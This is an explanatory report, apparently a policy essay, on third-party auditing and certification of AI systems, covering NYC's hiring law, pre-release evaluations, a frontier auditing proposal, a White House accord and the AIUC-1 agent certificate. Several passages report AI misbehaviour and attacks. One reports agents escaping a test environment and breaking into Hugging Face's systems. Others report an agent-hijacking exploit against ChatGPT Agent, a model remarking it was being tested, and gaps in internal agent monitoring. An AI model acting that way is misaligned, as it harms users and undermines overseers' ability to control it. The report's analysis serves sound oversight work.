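The companies that build the most advanced AI models have mostly decided for themselves how much outsiders may see. The first AI audit law that anyone could observe in practice covered a narrower subject, hiring. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for racial and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

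### A hiring law that let employers judge their own coverage

The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a poor result and still comply, although the figure might help a rejected candidate who sues under other discrimination laws.

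The city's rules specify the statistics but give much less detail on the examination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers published few audits under the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

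These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide whether it applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters also read each application can conclude that its tool falls outside the law, and does not have to tell anyone.

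The students found that 18 of the 391 employers had posted audits, which could mean either low or high compliance, depending on how many used a tool the law covers. If 60% did, the law would have applied to about 235 employers, and 8% of them would have posted audits. If only 5% did, it would have applied to about 20, and 90% of them would have complied.

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The city department in charge waited for complaints instead of looking for offenders. But when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had not used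 its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but fines don't deter violations if the department can't tell who is covered or recognise a deficient audit. A scheme for AI agents could avoid the first problem if someone other than the developer kept a public list of the agents that need a certificate, so that anyone could see which ones lacked it.

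### Tests before release

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, began letting outsiders test their models, though no law required it. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research do some of this testing, as do two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each developer negotiates its own terms. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

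Outside evaluators often have little time. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 and cautioned that it had worked fairly quickly and with only simple supporting software, so the model might be capable of more than the results showed. Apollo received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before its release. The model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in its own account of the model, and the disclosure was more informative than a hurried verdict would have been.

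OpenAI gave METR more access for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR could read some of the model's written reasoning. It also sent OpenAI a list of facts its conclusions depended on, such as whether training had made that reasoning misleading, and OpenAI answered. This improved on testing the model's outputs alone, but METR had to take many of the answers on trust. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report because it drew on confidential information. Readers cannot tell whether the approval changed anything important in the report.

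METR says it takes no payment from developers for such evaluations, so it does not depend on them for income the way a commercial laboratory depends on vendors. But it needs their permission, and a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time.

In 2025 government testers at CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other tools for its user. They combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, which would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, which had non-public information about OpenAI's safeguards, reported more than a dozen other weaknesses. CAISI needed expertise in both ordinary computer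 security and AI to build the attack, and a certification body would need laboratories with both.

Outsiders can examine a company's internal safeguards as well as its products. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that testers with deep access had found gaps in monitoring coverage, which OpenAI has since extended.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days for each review, but after industry objections the signed order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it, so a company left out of the briefings would not know what it was being asked to join, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release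 of its AI framework* points out. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to release the framework. Secrecy about a particular model's weaknesses can protect the public, but secrecy about how long a review lasts and what access it involves does not, and nobody can judge a favourable result without knowing both.

### What frontier AI auditing would add

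In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and 47 co-authors proposed a more systematic arrangement called frontier AI auditing. Under their definition, outside auditors rigorously check what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and also assess the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

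Unlike most testing before release, the proposed audits would cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if the developer uses it only internally, and that auditors who examine only one model can miss weak security or poor decisions elsewhere. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They would interview staff and see governance records, training processes and the inner workings of models. They would compare their findings with regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies, so a company with undemanding policies could not pass merely by following them.

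Not every audit would go equally deep, so the proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Access and duration | What the result can support | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access for a limited time, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | A starting point for all frontier developers |
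| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Broader access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Greater confidence about the company's systems, processes and risks | Research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | Confidence that the company is not deceiving the auditors about anything important | Research, followed by pilots |

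Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### AALs and EALs

The Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria also grade how thoroughly someone has examined a claim, but even at higher levels the vendor still chooses the claims and the scope. Windows 2000, for example, reached EAL4 against requirements that assumed friendly users. A higher AAL requires a wider examination as well as a deeper one, so a developer could not earn AAL-2 by having just one harmless part of its business inspected exhaustively.

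Combining breadth and depth in one scale has a drawback that the Orange Book's classes also had. An auditor might spend months on one agent, with full access to its model and software, without looking at the rest of the company. Such an audit could be what a buyer of the agent needs, but it has no obvious place on the AAL scale. Separate grades for scope and depth would be more informative, though harder to advertise.

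The top of the AAL scale is also more ambitious than the top of the EAL scale. Evaluators at high EALs check more of the vendor's evidence, but no EAL guarantees that they will detect deliberate deception by the vendor. That would be hard, since Huawei's centre in Banbury took years just to match source code to shipped software. An AI developer's auditors would have to establish that the developer had shown them the right model, the right test results and everywhere it was using the model.

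Neither the AAL nor the EAL scale measures safety. An auditor could conclude from an AAL-2 audit that a developer's safeguards are poor, but many customers would still read "audited to AAL-2" as praise, much as they took a high EAL to mean that a product was secure. Under the proposal, reports would follow a standard format and give the audit's scope, conclusions and reasoning, which would help customers who read them. But companies could publish shortened or redacted versions, so the public would depend on whoever decides what to cut. A rule against advertising the level without the auditor's main conclusion would be easy to enforce.

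A more practical worry is that an audit may be out of date almost as soon as it is finished. Brundage and colleagues accept that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. They propose periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, a further review after a new release or serious incident, and software to monitor smaller changes. FIPS 140 laboratories never had to work this fast, and their certificates still arrived too late for many buyers.

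Developers with the best record of outside testing would have to do little more to meet a starting point of AAL-1, since some of their evaluations already reach it. Other developers would have to do more. AAL-2 is more demanding, and there may not be enough competent people to carry out audits at that level. The American Common Criteria scheme also had trouble finding competent people to replace its reviewers. If several developers want AAL-2 audits at once, auditors will be under pressure to promote inexperienced staff or do less work on each audit.

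The two upper levels have the same problem as the Orange Book's A1 class, whose examples were mostly unfinished prototypes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials before anyone depends on those levels. Trials should also compare the results of AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits with later incidents. Common Criteria countries used assurance levels for some 20 years before researchers made a large-scale comparison between those levels and products' known flaws.

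Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters' Laboratories. These organisations would gain work if developers adopted the proposal. They also know better than most what current contracts prevent them from seeing, and the case for more access doesn't depend on who makes it. The proposal leaves open the harder question of who should choose and pay the auditors, and calls for urgent study of alternatives to payment by the audited company.

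### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent outside evaluators test each such model. The two main exceptions are for a model that is as safe as one already assessed and for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not find one.

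Both exceptions are reasonable in a new field, since repeating a test on a nearly identical model wastes scarce expertise. But the developer first judges whether a model is similar enough, as employers in New York judge whether the hiring law covers them. The EU's AI Office can question that judgement, but it needs staff who are able to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

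California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and describe how much they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

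These laws make some safety claims easier to check. Once a developer has publicly promised to run a particular test before release, an assessor has a specific claim to verify, and the state can penalise a false statement. But if no outsider has access to the developer's records, a false statement may be discovered only after an accident or through an employee.

Other state proposals would go further. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have increased demand for certificates, but it would also have given developers a reason to seek them as protection from blame, a motive Ross Anderson thought very harmful in older schemes. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures have focused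 on narrower subjects, mainly chatbots and automated decisions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, devotes a subtitle to transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Duball reports that Republican and Democratic members worked on it, but that Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September. The Speaker of the House said that technological progress had made an earlier set of legislative ideas obsolete.

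Britain has concentrated on the assessors. In a September 2025 roadmap, the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with the professionals, because methods and standards were not settled enough for the other two options. It planned to bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need, and it set aside £11 million for new assessment methods. Starting with professionals avoids the mistake of accrediting laboratories for a test that doesn't yet work, but for now it gives buyers little help in telling a careful firm from a careless one.

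### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement that, for the first time, committed all six companies to outside assessment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The two-page document sets out four layers of control. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an outside assessor is to check it independently. An independent board committee is to receive all their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

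Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a term under which each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

The last three words limit what the assessment must cover. If a company intends its monitoring to examine one in every thousand actions by its agents, an assessor can confirm that it does without asking whether that is enough. SOC 2 audits have the same weakness, since each company designs the controls that its auditor checks. The assessments that Brundage and colleagues propose would also compare the controls with outside standards.

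Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, instead criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. She adds that model experts and auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

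Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI, so her company would benefit if the accord's signatories had to use accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still accurate, at least for the quoted term, because "independent" appears there without a definition. Her remedy warrants more caution because, although accreditation can exclude unqualified firms, it did not stop the card industry's approved scanning companies from passing a faulty shop. Desai also welcomes a new service that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents.

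The companies agreed on dates at a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, engage an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the technical controls must meet |
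| 31 January 2027 (a target only) | Convene the independent board committee to check whether the company is complying |

Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. This could be useful if the auditors help expose weak standards while the companies can still change them. But an auditor that drafts the standards and later reports on whether the company meets them would be checking its own work. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

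The agreement is voluntary. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. None of the four commitments, as reported, requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so customers, insurers and the public may learn that an audit took place without learning the result. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its text acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense. Outsiders can still check in January whether each company has named its auditor, disclosed its other business with that firm and said what the auditor may see.

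### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor with a good contract still depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the signing, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

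The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. A company may have good reason to control how staff share secrets, even with an assessor it has invited, and the three may have broken a legitimate rule. Or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule to people who told the assessor something unwelcome. The messages, the wording of the policy and the wording of OpenAI's agreement with METR would help settle the matter.

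Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. Assessors need employees to speak openly because records are seldom clear without explanation. An employee can mention that a test was repeated until it gave a better result, or that a safeguard was off for a month, and the assessor then knows which records to request. If every answer has to go through a manager or a lawyer, the assessor may see only what the company has already decided to show.

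Developers and assessors could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing, before work begins, which employees may speak privately with the assessor, what they may disclose and how the assessor must protect it. The agreement could also bar the company from punishing anyone who keeps to those terms. Existing law may not protect employees who speak to a private assessor. California's act protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list private assessors.

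## 2025–2026: The first certificates for AI agents

A business that buys an AI agent to handle customer refunds may never see an audit of the developer of the agent's underlying model. But it can ask the agent's vendor for two kinds of certificate: ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1, which covers a particular agent and comes from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

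### Certifying the company or the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and works much like ISO 27001. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the company's system for managing AI, then checks whether the system works in practice. Certificates last three years, with a smaller audit each year, according to startiso.pages.dev's *Module 5*. In 2025 BSI, the British standards body, released ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the organisations that perform these audits.

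A well-managed vendor can still sell an agent that is easy to hijack. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both standards, says ISO 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its standard, AIUC-1, has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags.

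Counts of AIUC-1's requirements differ, partly because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 for the January 2026 version. The version of 15 July 2026 has 51 in force, as reproduced in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries. Six of the 51 call for outside testing, and most of the others call for policies, safeguards or records.

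### One agent's path to a certificate

Suppose a vendor wants to certify an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The vendor first decides what the certification will cover. In *What is AIUC-1*, Sigman (2026) advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which one to submit, and which tools and data to include.

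AIUC's staff then compare the agent with the standard and help the vendor fill any gaps. In AIUC's example of an agent that handles refunds, the vendor shows that the agent can use only approved tools and that the system limits the rate or value of transactions and records each use of a tool. The vendor may add human approval for sensitive actions as a supplementary control.

Next, AIUC attacks the agent, trying to make it take unauthorised actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its job. Other tests look for false statements, harmful replies and answers on subjects the agent should avoid. Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, mentions thousands of scenarios. *AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, puts the number above 5,000 but explains that many are variations on the same attack. A buyer learns more from how well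 the scenarios match the agent's tools and permissions than from how many there are.

Finally, an accredited firm audits the vendor's evidence and writes a report. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sigman, who works for Schellman, says most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. Kvist broadly confirmed a price range of five to six figures in dollars in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with AIUC's founders.

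The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a repeat test. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, so two current certificates may be based on different versions of the standard. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

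### What a certified agent may lack

In its submission, AIUC describes some of the 51 requirements as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent. An agent that users cannot stop could apparently be certified. Yet in the same document, AIUC recommends that a bank's staff be able to pause an agent and that the bank test whether this works.

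The standard is also lenient on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The vendor must "implement or document" guardrails, but none of the six testing requirements mentions such misuse. That may be reasonable for a refund agent built on another company's model, since the model's developer is better placed to test for catastrophic misuse. Kvist said in the interview that harms to society were the most disputed part of the standard, because individual buyers care less about them and checking for them can be expensive.

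The buyer's own settings also affect the risk. If the vendor submitted an agent that could refund up to $50 and a buyer raises the limit to $5,000, a successful attack could cost 100 times as much. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not show that a bank has configured a particular system properly. The founders said they were experimenting with certificates for individual customers' installations, which would address this problem more directly.

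### Who does what

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with advice from security executives and technical contributors |
| Pay for certification | The vendor |
| Help the vendor fill gaps | AIUC |
| Attack and test the agent | AIUC |
| Audit policies and controls | Accredited firms, such as Schellman and Sensiba |
| Accredit those firms | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
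| Arrange insurance for the agent | AIUC |
| Pay insurance claims | Insurance companies |

Accounts differ on who accredits the audit firms. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* describes Schellman as an AIUC-1 auditor accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. This is probably a misreading, because Schellman's own announcement mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO 42001, and Zeltser states that AIUC itself accredits AIUC-1's auditors. BSI also offers AIUC-1 audits, but the three accreditations it advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* are all for ISO 42001.

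AIUC's accreditation involves some checking. Sensiba held provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which an observer watches the firm at work, and announced its full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). But no higher body appears to check AIUC's own work on the scheme.

In the 1980s, the NSA also wrote criteria, tested products and issued the results, but vendors did not pay it. Zeltser reports the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. When AIUC tests an agent, for instance, it is partly judging repairs it helped to make. An audit firm that doubted AIUC's tests would have to challenge the company that accredits it.

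### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

Zeltser compares the scheme to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Kvist replies in the interview that the rating agencies had nothing at stake except trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game".

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. In the same interview, co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would bear the losses and pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so heavy losses would reduce or wipe out its income from the policies. Mindgard describes the same arrangement and names Beazley as one of the insurers.

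AIUC could hardly pay a single claim at the maximum cover by itself. SafeBase (2026) puts that maximum at $50 million, while *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million.

A simple model shows what restrains AIUC. Suppose it earns a fee f for certifying a doubtful agent and a commission c for insuring it. With probability p, the agent causes a large insured loss that year. AIUC then loses the commission, and its insurers leave, which costs it future business worth V. Its expected gain from passing the agent is

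f + (1 − p)c − pV.

With invented values of $50,000 for f and $20,000 for c, AIUC gains by passing the agent however dangerous it is if V is zero, but only when p is below about 1% if V is $7 million. So its share of the insurance profits does little to restrain it, and most of the restraint comes from the risk that insurers will stop working with it.

That pressure could be considerable, because insurers can compare claims from many agents. But it applies only to insured agents, and the insurance is optional. If an uninsured agent fails, the vendor, its customers or the public bear the loss, and AIUC keeps its fee. The founders cite Underwriters' Laboratories as a precedent, but the insurers who paid for fires set up that laboratory themselves. AIUC's reply is therefore partly right for insured agents and weak for the rest. The reply would be easier to judge if AIUC published its terms with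 the insurers and the share of certified agents that are insured.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1, since one company tests every agent.

### Uptake

AIUC does not appear to publish a total number of certified companies. Mindgard names ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, as the first. Recraft (2025) announced in December 2025 that it was the first image-generation company certified, and KPMG says it is the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI product. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a similar first in November 2026 for a financial software company. These firsts suggest that few direct competitors hold the certificate yet, which limits its use for comparing products.

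Larger figures in publicity usually refer to the membership of AIUC's consortium, which grew from more than 60 security executives in February 2026 to more than 250 later that year. Its members advise on the standard, and their employers may not have certified anything.

Established organisations have begun to publicly support AIUC-1. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public registry of cloud providers' security controls, announced that listed companies could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark makes certificates easier to find, but it is less useful as an endorsement because the Alliance contributed to the standard and the mark requires no further test.

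In October AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind SOC 2. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), so a buyer could get evidence on the vendor's general controls together with tests of its agent. But both schemes give the vendor considerable freedom over what the assessors examine, and combining them does not remove it. Schellman sells both SOC reports and AIUC-1 audits, so the joint offering could bring it more work.

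### Official work on agents

Mindgard describes AIUC-1 as the only published standard specifically for agents that includes both independent certification and attack testing. It expects AIUC-1 to face competition, most likely from NIST, and AIUC's submission lists NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative among its sources. A NIST standard would influence federal buyers, as NIST's encryption standard does. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, announced a group to work on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*).

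The EU's AI Act already provides for official certificates, but they cover high-risk AI systems in general rather than agents specifically. They can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out Britain's plans and favours starting with the people who do assessments. The government that published it left office in 2026, so the plans may change.

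### Do certified agents fail less often?

No public study appears to compare certified agents with uncertified ones. The nearest thing to evidence comes from AIUC's founders. In the interview, Kvist said that some kinds of attack succeeded up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing, and that the rate often fell by 90% after repairs. The host disclosed that he had invested in AIUC.

If these figures are typical, certification leads vendors to fix real weaknesses. But cutting a 25% success rate by 90% still lets one attack in 40 succeed. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 0.92). The repair would mainly force the attacker to try about ten times as often, which takes little effort if software writes the messages. Real attackers also adapt. The host cited research in which human testers got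 past every defence they faced, including ones that had stopped a fixed set of attacks.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing serious incidents involving certified and uncertified agents that do similar work with similar permissions. Researchers would also need records from before certification, because careful vendors may be more likely to apply. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses in a common way, recording the cause, the consequence, the configuration in use and the control that limited the damage. Those records would be very useful for the comparison if they also included whether the agent was certified and under which version of the standard.

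Such a comparison would need many agents. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents have a serious incident in a year and certification cuts that to 1%. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, probably far more than AIUC has certified.

Testing could give an answer much sooner. Researchers with no ties to AIUC could buy access to a few dozen certified agents and a matched set of uncertified ones. They could attack both groups with methods not in AIUC's library, without telling the vendors which agents they had chosen. They could attack each agent thousands of times, so even a small sample might show whether certified agents resist attacks that nobody prepared them for.

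## Who should choose, pay and check an agent's assessor

People often call an assessor independent because it is a separate organisation from the developer. But a separate organisation may still need the developer for its fee, its access or its next contract. Five questions help to locate the dependence:

- Who selects the assessor?
- Who pays it?
- Who decides what it may see?
- Who decides what it may publish?
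- Who checks its work?

An assessor can be independent of the company it assesses in some ways but not others. Huawei paid for the centre in Banbury that examined its products, but British officials approved the list of products to examine. METR takes no fee from developers for its evaluations but cannot test an unreleased model without their permission. Under AIUC-1, the vendor pays AIUC, and no higher body appears to check AIUC's tests.

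Terms of access and publication can limit even an honest assessor. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that this was the only outside investigation. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

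### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on whether an auditor's pay affects its findings comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required many polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

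The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group, 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the factories, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
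- In the second year, the fund paid by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some control factories, so the researchers could compare the two groups. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

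Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms, because audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned them than where the factory had hired them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control factories account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

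The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, but many remained over the legal limit, so the share of readings within it barely rose. Honest audits changed behaviour where someone was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

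### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat made part of the new system permanent. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that since 2015 software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose the assignments. The state also fixed the fees. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspected that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, was the reason.

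National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require random assignment of auditors too. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and make a designated agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance.

The missing repeat measurements may matter a great deal. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the work if the fee were too low. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. A scheme for AI agents that copied only the random assignment might not achieve an 80% improvement.

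### What is different about agents

The colleges could catch a false report because everyone accepted the same instruments and procedures for measuring pollution. A second laboratory can repeat some tests of agents in much the same way, by running the same attacks on the same version and comparing the results, allowing for chance. If an agent pays an unauthorised refund in 2% of attacks, two laboratories that each run 500 attacks will record ten such refunds on average, but one could easily record seven and the other 13 without either making a mistake.

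Open-ended testing is harder to check. If a second laboratory hijacks an agent that the first one passed, the first may have been careless, or the second may have had a lucky idea. Paying assessors when their results match a repeat test could discourage them from trying unusual attacks.

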